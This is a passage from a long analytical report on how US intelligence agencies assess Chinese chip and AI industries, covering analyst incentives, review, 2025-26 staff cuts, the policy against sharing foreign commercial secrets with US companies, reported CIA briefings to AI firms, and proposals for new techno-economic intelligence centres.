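Johnston heard this from many of the people he interviewed. One analyst said that a colleague with a single paragraph in a daily brief would get more recognition than the author of a 12-page study. Another said his group had given its $5,000 "team award" to the person who published the most. A third analyst recalled having 60 per cent of his time for long-term work about 15 years earlier, but 20 to 25 per cent when interviewed. These are individual recollections, not averages, and a minority of analysts said they had enough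 time.

The commission also found that the agencies often rewarded analysts for writing more pieces rather than deeper ones. In its most extreme example, an analyst of Iraqi weapons was so busy with current items that he stopped reading the incoming reports and left them to a junior colleague with no expertise in the subject. It also cited a 1994 CIA study in which analysts had to scan 200 to 300 documents in two hours each day, or 24 to 36 seconds per document. At that speed, an analyst could easily miss an unusual order for substrates unless they already knew what the packaging company normally bought.

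Another disadvantage of technical assessments, the commission found, was that people generally saw them as too cumbersome for the daily brief and hard for a non-technical briefer to discuss with the president. The imagined analyst could state her conclusion in one sentence, but she would need several pages to explain why the orders suggest better yield rather than stockpiling. If the brief includes only that sentence and the president asks how she knows, the briefer may have no answer.

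Presidents and their advisers may want current reporting, so the agencies are not obviously wrong to work this way. One manager told Johnston, "I've never had a customer tell me they want more to read." Other managers said their customers liked longer studies, and 18 customers are too few to settle the matter. The commission accepted that only the president could decide how to receive intelligence.

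A short item in the daily brief could even help the analyst. Several senior officials told the commission that they read the brief largely to keep up with what the president was hearing, so a paragraph about the factory might reach the Commerce Secretary faster than any study. But the paragraph will be reliable only if someone has done the long research first.

### Specialising in one industry

An analyst who wants promotion usually does better by moving between subjects and into management than by studying the same factories for a decade. Analysts who move for this reason leave a subject just as they are getting good at it, and their successors have to learn it from the beginning.

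The evidence that careers shape analysis is mostly indirect. Managers of technical analysts told the 2005 commission that they had trouble keeping staff because people hired for their expertise kept getting moved to other topics. In 2020 the House Intelligence Committee recommended that economists, technologists and other experts be able to specialise narrowly without hurting their chances of promotion. That suggests specialising did hurt their chances, but the committee published no promotion figures. The committee also suggested more temporary postings to other agencies. Such a posting can teach an analyst who her customers are, but it also takes her away from the subject she studies.

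Since about 2000 the CIA has had a Senior Analytic Service, in which analysts can reach high rank without becoming managers. The number of its members who study foreign technology is not public.

Moving analysts between posts makes it harder for them to build expertise, which comes from seeing many cases. Johnston cites research showing that a radiologist sees about 48,000 cases during a four-year residency. An analyst who follows 20 chip factories and gets one useful report on each per quarter would see only 240 cases in a three-year posting. She would need many more years to learn what a normal improvement in yield looks like.

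Johnston, among others, warns that specialists have blind spots too. He cites more than 200 experiments in which simple statistical models generally forecast at least as well as experts. He also describes an economist who sees a country buying chemical supplies and treats this as ordinary investment. A chemist might recognise the ingredients of a particular chemical agent but not know whether the spending was unusual. In the chip case, an engineer might readily accept that yield had doubled, while an economist would ask whether the packaging company was stockpiling substrates before new sanctions.

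Experts can beat the models when they know something important that the models leave out. Johnston's example is a judge who has gone to the theatre every Friday for ten years. A model will predict that she'll go this Friday, but someone who knows that she broke her leg on Thursday will not. A source's report on current yield is similar information. The evidence on blind spots is therefore a reason to have specialists check each other's work rather than replace them with generalists. Johnston adds that a team needs a shared goal and clear roles, or its members will drift back to their own subjects.

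### Why secret reports count for more

The prestige of secret reports affects how analysts test their ideas. Most of the analysts Johnston asked said they considered secretly collected information more important than public information. They used public sources to fill gaps and secret ones to test their ideas. One told him that the agency's contribution was its secret sources, since "everybody has access to the Web and CNN".

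Relying on secret reports can make analysts repeat themselves. Johnston argues that these reports are less varied than public information because they come through a few channels and in fixed formats. An analyst who tests a theory only against secret reports is more likely to confirm what her office already thinks.

Suppose the only secret report on the imagined factory is an eight-month-old intercept in which a manager puts the yield at 30 per cent. That figure may have been accurate at the time. A reviewer could ask why purchase records, which any company can buy, should outweigh the manager's own words. The best reply is that the purchase records are more recent, but the analyst will have to make that argument to colleagues who see secret reports as the agency's main contribution.

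Secrecy also makes it harder to share findings. The House Intelligence Committee found that restricting reports to small groups of approved readers made it difficult for decision-makers to reach a common view of China. If an analyst cites an intercept, an export-control official may not be allowed to read her paper, but if she leaves the intercept out, her colleagues may think she has ignored the best evidence.

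Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a Chinese company that learns how an agency got its figures will change its habits. Johnston thinks there is a best balance between secrecy and openness. He drew a graph to illustrate the idea but had no measurements to show where that balance is.

### What happens in review

The analysts Johnston interviewed usually began by reading what their own office had published. Contradicting it could be embarrassing. One said, "We already briefed one thing. I can't go in there and change it now." Another had disagreed with the office's view as a newcomer and was now "more careful". If the imagined analyst's office told the White House six months ago that yield would stay near 30 per cent, some of her paper's reviewers will have approved that judgement.

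Other agencies then comment, and they may honestly disagree about what the same evidence means. A small calculation shows how. Suppose the analyst thought, before the new orders, that there was a 10 per cent chance of yield doubling, or odds of 1 to 9. She judges the substrate orders to be four times as likely if yield has doubled as if it hasn't, and the greater similarity between chips three times as likely. If the two signs are independent, her new odds are

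$$\frac{1}{9} \times 4 \times 3 = \frac{12}{9}$$

which is a probability of 57 per cent. An analyst at another agency accepts all of this but started with a probability of 3 per cent. He ends up at 27 per cent. Under the agencies' common standards for expressing uncertainty, she should call the doubling "likely" and he should call it "unlikely".

They could both sign a sentence saying that yield "may be improving", but it would do little to help an official decide whether to tighten a rule. The official would learn more from seeing both estimates and why they differ. The 2005 commission found that analysts often did not provide this. Some senior policymakers said they had waited weeks for answers because analysts were reluctant to admit that the agencies disagreed.

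Coordination between agencies seems to pull a paper towards the majority view, which makes it vague when the agencies are split and overconfident when most of them share a mistake. In the October 2002 estimate on Iraq, most agencies concluded that aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were meant for enriching uranium. The Energy Department's specialists, who knew the most about the equipment, thought the tubes were probably for something else. They were right but outnumbered, and the estimate as a whole was far too confident.

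It can also save an analyst from an error. For example, someone at another agency may know that the packaging company has just taken on a second chipmaker as a customer. That would explain the extra substrates even if yield had not changed.

### False alarms and missed developments

Analysts may also stay quiet because a false alarm would cost them more than a missed development. If *F* is the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of missing a real change, it makes sense to warn when the probability of the change is higher than

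$$p^{*} = \frac{F}{F + M}$$

Suppose missing the doubling would harm the country nine times as much as a false alarm. Officials should then want a warning at any probability above 10 per cent. But the analyst may expect a false alarm to damage her reputation three times as much as missing the doubling, since nobody can easily prove that she should have spotted it. To protect her reputation, she would warn only above 75 per cent. At 57 per cent, she would therefore have a personal reason to keep quiet even though the country would be better served by a warning.

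The weights are invented, but some evidence supports the pattern. Gregory Treverton, an intelligence scholar, wrote in the foreword to Johnston's book that analysts put much more emphasis on avoiding error than on imagining surprises. Johnston found that new analysts worried about getting facts wrong, while senior analysts, managers and customers worried about being surprised. The person most likely to notice an odd order is often a new analyst, who therefore has the most reason to hesitate.

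The penalties are different for terrorism. The 2005 commission found that agencies were sending the president trivial reports about threats, partly to protect themselves from later blame. One official complained that the agencies were more concerned with how a future inquiry would judge them than with preparing for the next attack. An analyst who misses a rise in chip yield is much less likely to face an inquiry than one who misses an attack, because a rise in yield usually has no specific date or victims.

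Penalties also change after each failure. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was further along than the agencies had thought. That made analysts more willing to assume the worst in 2002, with disastrous results. The commission considered the most damaging weakness in analysts' work to be their failure to say when they had too little information. Rewarding analysts simply for raising more alarms would make that weakness worse. Johnston said in a later interview, Statecraft's *How to Be a Good Intelligence Analyst*, that the agencies are the first to be "thrown under the bus". An analyst who expects this has a good reason to be cautious.

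### Missing engineers and business experts

In May 2024 Casey Blackburn, who then headed the technology and economic security unit in the national intelligence director's office, told a conference in Washington, "Business acumen, we're very short on that when it comes to analyzing national security," according to The Washington Times (2024). Beth Sanner, a former senior CIA official, said at the same event that the intelligence agencies lacked people who understood mergers and acquisitions.

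Blackburn was in a good position to judge, since he was the unit's founding head and President Biden's intelligence briefer, according to the University of Virginia's *Casey Blackburn*. But he spoke from experience and gave no staff count, and a unit that is trying to grow has a reason to stress the shortage.

Sanner once turned down an employee's request to take a graduate business degree, and said she couldn't have kept the employee from moving to the private sector anyway. A manager who expects trained people to leave has little reason to train them, so the shortage can persist.

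Security clearances discourage technical recruits. *Rightly Scaled, Carefully Open, Infinitely Agile*, a 2020 report by a subcommittee of the House Intelligence Committee, states that clearances had until recently taken two years on average, and five for some candidates. An engineer with another offer is unlikely to wait that long. By the time of the report, the average processing time for a Top Secret clearance had fallen from 411 days to 79. The subcommittee's figures don't show how many engineers gave up, or whether the improvement lasted.

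The agencies also hire only American citizens. According to the subcommittee, more than half of people with doctorates working in engineering, computing and mathematics in the United States were born abroad. Many have become citizens, but investigators may take longer to vet a candidate with family in China. The House committee's 2020 review includes a finding about clearance policies and people who know China well, but its content is redacted.

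Federal pay limits make it harder to recruit and keep technical analysts. The main federal pay scale was capped at $195,200 in 2025, and an experienced chip designer or AI researcher can earn several times that. The work itself attracts some people, but the 2005 commission found that technical analysts became frustrated when managers moved them away from it.

Without an engineer to consult, the imagined analyst may not know that extra substrates could also be replacements for a faulty batch. She might then raise a false alarm, or drop a sound finding because she can't answer a simple question about it.

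The agencies don't have to employ every expert they need. The commission suggested that some kinds of knowledge might be better sought outside the agencies, since economists at the Federal Reserve or in large companies often understand current markets better. Relying on outsiders would leave analysts more time for questions that nobody else is trying to answer. But the agencies would still need people who know which outsider to ask and can judge the answer.

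### Three explanations of intelligence failure

Three political scientists explain failures like these in different ways. Amy Zegart argues that agencies fail mainly because they do not adapt. For *Spying Blind* (2007), she examined reports on intelligence and counterterrorism published between the end of the Cold War and September 2001. Of their 340 recommendations for the intelligence agencies, the government fully carried out 35 and did nothing about 268. She blames the agencies' habits, officials' self-interest and the division of power between Congress and the president more than individual mistakes.

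The record on technology fits her argument. In 2005 the commission cited a study in which the Intelligence Science Board, a panel of outside experts, said scientific and technical intelligence was "not what the nation needs". Chinese technology "leapfrogging" was among the subjects of most concern. Nineteen years later, Blackburn still described a serious shortage of skills. However, a count of recommendations treats them all as equally good, and officials may have had sound reasons to reject some.

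Robert Jervis puts more weight on how people reason. In a study for the CIA, he examined why the agency failed to foresee the Iranian revolution, and he later examined the mistaken judgment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) he argued that analysts in both cases relied heavily on what seemed plausible and didn't realise how little the evidence added. He thought better methods would have made the Iraq analysts less certain, but probably wouldn't have led them to conclude that Iraq had no such weapons. In the chip case, reviewers might reject a report that yield has doubled because everyone knows the factory lacks the best machines. They should ask what they would expect to see if yield had doubled.

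Richard Betts is the most pessimistic of the three about reform. He argued in a 1978 article, *Analysis, War, and Decision*, that some failures are inevitable because each remedy tends to create a new problem. For instance, more warnings mean more false alarms, and officials who hear too many of them stop listening. He also thought that in the best-known failures, the decision-makers who received the intelligence usually made the worst mistakes. His cases were mainly wars and surprise attacks, so they may be a poor guide to slow industrial change.

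Johnston's work supports part of Betts's case. Johnston suggested that the best ways to be accurate might be incompatible with the best ways to avoid surprise. An analyst who looks for the most probable explanation will usually be right but will miss rare events, while one who looks for rare events will often be wrong.

No reform could have enabled analysts to predict exactly when a laboratory would invent a new way to train AI models. But people inside a company already know its factory's yield. If yield has been at 60 per cent for six months, the agencies can't blame their ignorance of it on the unpredictability of technology. They may have lacked a source, or someone may have had the evidence and failed to recognise it.

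Betts's point about decision-makers applies at the last step. Suppose the finding survives review and reaches an export-control official as "likely, but the agencies disagree". The agencies have done their job, but she may still wait for proof, especially if her bureau recently told Congress that the factory's output is low. Or she may believe the finding but decide that a tighter rule would hurt American toolmakers too much.

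### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

President Trump promised during his 2024 campaign to overhaul the intelligence agencies, The Cipher Brief reported. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that his administration planned to cut about 1,200 CIA jobs over several years. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that her office would shrink by more than 40 per cent. In 2026 Bill Pulte announced a 30 per cent cut. If both cuts to the office were made in full, and the second applied to the remaining staff, it would have about 42 per cent of its original workforce.

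No public study has examined how the cuts have changed analysts' behaviour, so their effects have to be inferred, and the experience of the 1990s is worrying. According to the 2005 commission, the number of analysts fell by more than a third between the late 1980s and the late 1990s. Many of the best left because they could easily find other jobs, and later recruits had few mentors. George Tenet, the CIA's director from 1997 to 2004, replied that the commission had ignored his efforts to rebuild the workforce. But even he said that before those efforts the agencies had been "nearly in Chapter 11", or close to bankruptcy (Los Angeles Times, 2005). An analyst who understands chips or AI can find other work more easily now than most analysts could then.

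Daily deadlines also tend to remain after staff cuts because the president still expects a morning brief, while long studies are easier to postpone. Gabbard's plan went beyond postponing studies and closed the Strategic Futures Group, which published a report on long-term global trends every four years. She said her office had become bloated and that the changes would save more than $700 million a year.

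One possible benefit of smaller staffs is that fewer offices would have to approve a paper, so it may reach an official sooner and with less vague wording. An article in The Cipher Brief asked whether the growth of the Director's office had strengthened the agencies or made the office worse at bringing their work together. The effect of cuts depends largely on which jobs disappear. The imagined finding would move faster with one less layer of reviewers, but it could fail without the one colleague who understands packaging.

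The dismissals of 2025 may have affected analysts' willingness to disagree more than the job cuts did. In May Gabbard removed the two most senior officials of the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole intelligence community. The council had recently contradicted the administration's claim that Venezuela's government was directing a criminal gang. Gabbard's office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence. In August the Pentagon dismissed the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose analysts had produced an early assessment that American strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months. Officials did not publicly give that assessment as the reason.

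Neither dispute was about technology, and the CIA's leaders say they want more work on China's chips and AI. But an analyst who reports that Chinese chip yields have doubled also suggests that export controls are working less well than officials have claimed. After the dismissals, she may worry that even an accurate report could hurt her career.

Blackburn has since become dean of the Sherman Kent School, where the CIA trains its analysts. He can now teach new analysts some of the business knowledge he found lacking, but the school does not decide who gets promoted.

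## Whether spy agencies may share foreign commercial secrets with US companies

An American chipmaker would want to know if a Chinese rival had doubled its yield, and especially how. US intelligence agencies may collect this information for officials who decide on export controls, but not to help the chipmaker compete. They have followed some version of this rule since at least the 1970s. In December 2026, the Washington Post reported that the CIA was briefing American AI companies on their Chinese rivals, so the rule may be weakening.

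### What the rule forbids and allows

President Obama put the rule in writing in January 2014, in Presidential Policy Directive 28, which limited signals intelligence after Edward Snowden's leaks. The directive, as quoted in *The Norm against Economic Espionage for the Benefit of Private Firms* (Rascoff, 2016), lets agencies collect "foreign private commercial information or trade secrets" only to protect the national security of the United States or its partners and allies. They may not collect it to give American companies or industries a "competitive advantage". A footnote exempts some economic purposes, including "identifying trade or sanctions violations or government influence or direction". If a foreign firm bribes an official to win a contract, an agency may therefore expose the bribe even if an American bidder benefits.

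In October 2022, President Biden repeated the ban in Executive Order 14086, which also covers signals intelligence. Under the order, collecting trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage is "not a legitimate objective". Biden revoked most of Obama's directive at the same time, so his order is now the main written rule.

The written ban is narrower than the policy officials describe. It covers intercepts but not information from recruited agents. It also restricts only the purpose of collection, so it doesn't clearly cover an agency that collects a secret for the government and later decides to share it. In 2013 James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, said more broadly that the agencies did not steal trade secrets for American companies or "give intelligence we collect to" them to make them more competitive.

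The table applies the rule to some hypothetical cases.

| What an agency does | Status |
|---|---|
| Intercepts a Chinese chipmaker's yield figures for export-control officials | Allowed |
| Warns an American company that foreign spies are after its designs | Allowed |
| Tells an American exporter that its customer is a front for a banned buyer | Allowed |
| Intercepts a foreign ministry's position to help American trade negotiators | Allowed |
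| Intercepts a manufacturing recipe because an American competitor asked for it | Forbidden in writing |
| Recruits an engineer to get the same recipe for the competitor | Forbidden by policy only |
| Intercepts yield figures for officials, then gives them to the competitor | Forbidden by policy, unclear in writing |

"National security" can also be interpreted broadly. Rascoff points out that an agency could help a company make money as long as it could argue that the company's success made the country safer. During the Cold War the CIA gave stolen Soviet weapons plans to American defence contractors to help them design better aircraft and missiles, according to TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026). So the agencies have never been completely banned from giving secrets to companies. Outsiders can't check whether they have obeyed the partial ban, and after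 Snowden's leaks Germany's domestic intelligence service investigated whether they had broken it.

### Fifty years of refusals

In the early 1970s, as Japanese carmakers began to threaten US carmakers, President Nixon's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board considered whether spies should help American manufacturers. Gerard Burke, who headed the board, recalled that it discussed the question "ad nauseam". Members thought the companies needed support but saw "obvious conflicts of interest" if the government provided it.

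Stansfield Turner raised the idea again when he ran the CIA under President Carter. His officers protested because, he later wrote, they "did not see helping business as being part of their mission". Turner tried once more in a 1991 Foreign Affairs article, when the Cold War was ending and many Americans feared Japan's economy more than the Soviet military. He wanted the agencies to keep foreign breakthroughs from surprising the country, and he asked, "why should America be concerned about stealing and employing economic secrets?"

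Agencies were already free to warn the government about foreign technology, but giving foreign firms' secrets to American companies would have required a change of policy. The CIA's director, Robert Gates, ruled out commercial espionage in 1992, and his successor, James Woolsey, did the same in 1993 after a White House review. In 1996 a bipartisan commission on intelligence called for better economic intelligence but "strongly" supported the ban on secretly collecting foreign firms' proprietary information to help American companies. It wrote that the agencies' job was to "provide support to the Government, not to the private sector".

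Other governments disagreed. Pierre Marion, who ran French intelligence in the early 1980s, admitted that President Mitterrand had ordered him to steal American companies' technology. Yet Mitterrand also told Reagan about the Farewell documents.

In 2015 Obama persuaded China, and then the G20 group of large economies, to condemn hacking for commercial advantage. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, concluded three years later that Chinese commercial theft "never came close to ceasing".

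### Why the norm lasted

Rascoff, a law professor at New York University, doubts the usual explanations for the American norm against sharing these secrets with companies. Officials often say they couldn't choose fairly between competing companies, but their favourite example is that they may not spy on Airbus for Boeing, which has no major American rival in large airliners. Others say America can't punish foreigners for stealing trade secrets while stealing them itself. But the law against such theft dates from 1996, long after the norm began, and America jails foreign spies while running its own.

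Goldsmith's explanation is self-interest. American companies have more secrets worth stealing than their competitors, so the country gains if everyone abstains. Suppose *G* is what a country would earn by stealing for its companies, *L* what it loses to foreign theft, and *r* the share of those losses that its own restraint prevents. Restraint pays if

$$rL > G$$

Suppose US companies would gain $10 billion a year from shared secrets (*G*) and lose $100 billion a year to foreign theft (*L*). With these invented figures, restraint leaves them better off only if it prevents more than a tenth of the theft. Rascoff objects to this explanation based on self-interest because the United States kept the norm even when it would have gained by dropping it. He argues that self-interest should also have led other developed countries to adopt the norm, yet America was an outlier until shortly before he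 wrote.

He offers two explanations of his own. One is that the norm protected the CIA from capture, in which a government body ends up serving the businesses it deals with. The CIA's leaders had seen how closely the Pentagon was tied to its contractors, and may have wanted to avoid similar ties. The other is the CIA's culture. Its officers saw themselves as an elite with a calling, and Gates liked to quote one who had told him, "I'm prepared to give my life for my country, but not for a company."

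The cultural explanation fits Turner's defeat well, since he was an admiral from outside the agency and its career staff stopped him. But much of the evidence is public statements by CIA leaders, who had good reason to give a noble motive. Rascoff doesn't claim that his two theories explain the whole record.

In 2016 he predicted that the norm might weaken. Agencies and companies were working more closely to defend against hackers, and the NSA, where the old CIA culture had little influence, was becoming more important. He also expected lawyers to stretch the exceptions. Surprisingly, the strongest reported challenge has come from the CIA, whose officers had defended the norm most firmly.

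### Ellis's remarks and China's reply

On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused Chinese AI companies of copying American models. The same day, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, spoke publicly about spying on Chinese firms. According to Global Times, he justified it by saying that the competition with China is economic. The New York Times called such openness "rare". Neither presidential text prohibits spying on Chinese companies to collect information for the government.

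Three days later, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry cited the 2014 directive and the 2022 order and accused Washington of ignoring its own limits, according to the ministry's full statement in Chinese. The ministry described the restriction correctly but hadn't shown a breach, because Ellis had not said that American companies would receive the secrets. Its charge of double standards was harder to dismiss. Washington has long complained that Chinese spies steal from American companies, and few people in Beijing are likely to care whether stolen information goes to US officials or to competitors.

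The remarks also raised tensions before the two leaders' planned meeting, as CNA's *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026) noted.

In October David Cohen, the CIA's deputy director under Obama and Biden, called for Washington to lift the ban openly. His Foreign Affairs essay, *The Case for Economic Espionage* (2026), described Ellis's announcement as an apparent first step. Later that month China's Commerce Ministry published draft rules to protect Chinese companies' trade secrets from foreigners, according to Guancha's *CIA前高官直说了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a South China Morning Post article. The timing doesn't show that the rules were a response to Cohen or Ellis.

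### The Nvidia scandal

In early December Nvidia was in trouble over its sales to Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, and over the smuggling of its chips to China. According to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Huang had also had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

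On 3 December Jensen Huang told senators he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", but said Nvidia had complied with export controls. Three days later, in the NPR interview *Former CIA Deputy Director on acting against state-sponsored economic espionage*, Rascoe (2026) asked Cohen whether the "Nvidia scandal" made his proposal more urgent.

The scandal is a weak argument for lifting the ban. Smuggling breaks American trade rules, so an agency that suspected a customer could already have warned Nvidia. It is not yet clear whether anyone did. A Republican senator has demanded letters that would show what the Commerce Department told the company (Gioino, 2026, *'Troubling and potentially telling'*). If Nvidia ignored a warning, more intelligence would not have helped, but if an agency had good evidence and kept it from the company, it failed to give a warning that the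 rules allowed.

The case also shows a risk in Cohen's plan. An agency that shares secrets with a company has to trust the company's senior staff, but may not know about all their personal connections.

### The CIA's briefings to AI companies

The Washington Post reported on 8 December that the CIA's briefings included some top-secret intelligence and analysis. The newspaper wrote that the briefings "appear to break with a long-standing policy", according to Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026).

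One current and two former officials confirmed the programme, and one of the former officials said the CIA had set up a new unit to run it. Two of the three named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI as recipients. The briefings reportedly cover China's progress, setbacks and AI strategy, as well as the American technologies Chinese spies are seeking. The current official said the government had notified Congress.

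The Post could not confirm which companies take part in the briefings or how detailed the material is. The companies declined to comment or didn't respond. The CIA declined to comment, including on how the briefings fit with Biden's order. Stan noted that the Post disclosed a content partnership with OpenAI.

Much depends on how detailed the shared intelligence is. A warning that Chinese spies want a company's model weights is the kind of help agencies have given for decades. A general account of China's strategy might add little to what a good newspaper could provide. But suppose the CIA tells an American laboratory that a Chinese rival spent months on a certain training method and gave up. If the laboratory was about to test the method on 5,000 chips for 30 days, at $2 per chip-hour, the information would save it $7.2 million, giving it a commercial advantage even though it received no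 stolen files.

The CIA could defend even that briefing by arguing that it collected the information for the government and only later decided to share it, that the information came from an agent and so fell outside an order on signals intelligence, or that the purpose was national security. Each argument is plausible under the written rule, but the first two would be hard to reconcile with Clapper's promise. If the officials described the programme accurately, the CIA has probably departed from the old policy, though it may not have broken the order.

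Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said the next day that American agencies had "mischaracterized competition as a security issue" and stolen other countries' trade secrets. Beijing had made much the same accusation in September, but this time there was a report that American companies were receiving the results.

### The case for lifting the ban

The best argument for allowing sharing is that US restraint has achieved very little with China. Cohen cites a CSIS count of 224 known cases of Chinese-sponsored espionage against the United States between 2000 and 2023, more than half of them aimed at commercial technology. By Goldsmith's reasoning, if restraint gains almost nothing from China, as seems to be the case, the United States is giving up the benefits of sharing for almost nothing in return.

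Cohen also argues that the original reasons for the ban no longer hold. The US government used to leave markets alone, but now it subsidises chip plants and blocks exports. Government programmes used to produce most technology that mattered for security, whereas AI and quantum computing now depend largely on private companies. When America was ahead, it had more to lose than to gain from commercial spying, but China has caught up or is catching up in many fields.

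In *Should American Spies Steal Commercial Secrets?*, Baker (2025) reaches a similar conclusion more cautiously. He was the NSA's general counsel in the early 1990s, when its lawyers responded to every proposal to share commercial secrets by asking which company would get them. He now sees this as institutional caution rather than a legal argument. He also says that no other country has given up commercial espionage, though Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, has said that four others follow a version of the American norm. Baker notes that British law lets agencies protect the country's "economic well-being", but this doesn't prove that Britain passes secrets to its companies.

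*Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 2*, a report by the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, treats competition with China in industries such as chips, AI and aerospace as mostly win-lose. It argues that strength in these industries is itself a form of national power. The report proposes more than 100 measures to slow China down and would judge each by whether it weakens these Chinese industries without hurting American firms.

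Obama and Biden based the presidential ban on a distinction between protecting the country and helping its companies compete. That distinction means little to anyone who considers an American chipmaker's market share part of national power, because a stolen manufacturing recipe that raises that share would serve both purposes. Much of the disagreement over the ban is about how many industries should count as part of national power in this way.

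Cohen and Baker would both limit the sharing of foreign commercial secrets with US companies. Cohen would let agencies spy for companies only against adversaries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and share the results only in designated frontier technologies. He also wants rules and oversight to preserve competition and prevent political or personal use of the secrets.

Baker would share secrets first with companies in industries that China has targeted for security reasons. The companies would have to obtain clearances, submit to cybersecurity audits, accept limits on foreign investors and have a realistic chance of beating their competitors. He thinks defence contractors and makers of technology with military uses are the most likely recipients. Strict limits on foreign investment could be awkward for AI developers, since OpenAI and xAI have both raised funds from Gulf investors.

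### The objections

Favouritism is the most serious objection to sharing secrets. A secret that makes one company richer costs its competitors money, and they may never learn why. George Tenet, as CIA director, asked which companies he was supposed to help: "Corporate giants? The little guy?" Peter Chase, a former American diplomat at the German Marshall Fund, sees a clear danger of corruption once the government has something valuable to give away. The five companies named to the Post are already large, and a start-up with a better idea might not know it could ask for a briefing.

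Political connections could also influence which companies receive intelligence. Trump called Huang twice while Huang was briefly out as Nvidia's chief executive, and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the board about his return, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*. This had nothing to do with sharing intelligence, but leaders who take such an interest in who runs a company might also take an interest in which companies the CIA briefs.

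Intelligence officers could also become corrupt. Baker suspects, though he admits he may be wrong, that Chinese military hackers started working for whichever companies paid them most, and that this helps explain why Xi Jinping handed much of their work to another agency. Poorly paid officials in any country would face the same temptation if they knew what a stolen design was worth.

Chase also thinks commercial spying would undermine intellectual property. Companies disclose their inventions because they trust governments to protect them, and he asks who would apply for patents in a country known for stealing technology. Patents are a poor example, because patent offices publish the applications anyway. His argument is stronger for confidential information that companies must give regulators, such as a drug maker's production methods. Cohen's focus on adversaries would reduce the damage,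 but French or Korean companies might worry that their countries would be targeted later.

China is likely to retaliate, though perhaps not by stealing more, since it already steals a lot. It has threatened to use its Counter-Espionage Law, and it could arrest employees or shut companies out of its market. An AI laboratory that receives intelligence may do little business in China, but its owner may have more at stake. Elon Musk, for example, owns an AI laboratory and also runs Tesla, which has a large factory in Shanghai.

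A company can expose a source simply by using what it has learned. If an American laboratory abandons a training method a week after its Chinese rival does, the rival's security staff may wonder who talked. Leaks become more likely as more people know. Suppose five companies each clear ten employees, and each employee has a 1 per cent chance of leaking something in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is

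$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$$

or almost two in five. Given how many agents the CIA lost in China after 2010, such a risk might be worth taking to stop a theft, but much less so to save a company $7 million.

Potential agents may also object. Randall Fort, a former State Department official, asked whether people would still betray secrets to the United States if they thought only a company would benefit. A Chinese engineer who hates the Communist Party might risk prison to weaken it, but probably not to raise Google's profits. The CIA's own officers may feel the same way. Baker wants any scheme to avoid devaluing their sacrifices, and he warns that an officer who looks down on commercial work will do it badly.

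### Whether the government would understand more

Most arguments for sharing concern the benefits to companies, but Baker's point about customers also applies to the government's own knowledge. Good intelligence, he says, needs a demanding reader who keeps explaining why a report isn't useful. He recalls hearing about a general who was about to send heavy tanks into the desert before the first war with Iraq. The general's briefings were excellent, but when he asked how deep the sand was, nobody could answer.

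AI researchers could be readers of this kind. If an analyst thought a Chinese laboratory's secret training method was a breakthrough, a researcher at an American company could say that her team had found it a year earlier. She might also notice that the important detail was the laboratory's unusual choice of chips, and she could say how good her company's unreleased models are.

All of this depends on the companies telling the CIA what they know in return. The officials who spoke to the Post described what the CIA tells companies, but not what it learns from them. If an officer only delivers a briefing, the companies gain but the government's estimates don't improve. Even a good conversation would mainly improve analysis, because an American researcher can explain a puzzling report but can't supply yield figures or test results that no agent has obtained.

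Sharing could even leave the government knowing less. Suppose an agent in a Chinese laboratory can meet her case officer six times a year and answer five questions each time. If companies choose ten of those 30 questions, officials get only 20. The companies would probably ask how their rival trained its model, while export-control officials need to know how many chips the laboratory has and where they came from. A US company that wants lighter regulation or government money also has a reason to tell the CIA that China is close behind.

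The government could get most of the benefit without lifting the ban. An agency could give a few engineers security clearances, show them only as much of a report as they need to judge it, and use their answers in its own assessments. The agency would have to stop them from passing what they learned to their employers, but the purpose would be to inform the government, which both presidents allowed. Lifting the ban would mainly add to what the companies know, so Cohen and Baker have a case for lifting it only if helping those companies is worth the risk to sources and the likely favouritism.

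## Proposals for new organisations

Chip engineers and AI researchers could help the government make sense of intelligence on Chinese companies, but few of them work where they would see it. Several groups have proposed new organisations to bring such experts together with the facts, which are now scattered among intelligence agencies, departments, companies and public records. The proposals differ on whether the organisation should handle secrets, where it should sit and whom it should serve. Some of the proposed organisations have similar names but would answer different questions.

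### The main designs

*Intelligence in An Age of Data-Driven Competition*, a paper from the Special Competitive Studies Project, proposes a National Techno-Economic Intelligence Center. The project is a Washington think tank chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The centre would combine the Commerce Department's data on companies and industries with reports from the intelligence agencies. Its analysts would keep a "dashboard" of foreign industries, supply chains and individual firms, and use it to forecast, for example, how a rival would react to sanctions. Officials across the government would see the results, and American companies would get warnings about theft and weak points in their supply chains.

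The project didn't choose a department to host the centre. At a minimum, it called for an office at Commerce to combine the same two kinds of information. It argued that nobody now has a complete view, because security concerns limit the CIA's work with outside data providers, Treasury's intelligence office concentrates on illicit finance, and Commerce's statisticians mostly study the American economy.

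The dashboard could help analysts notice changes sooner, such as a jump in a chip plant's orders of packaging materials. The centre would still need a well-placed source to learn the reason for a change, or at least an engineer who could make a good guess.

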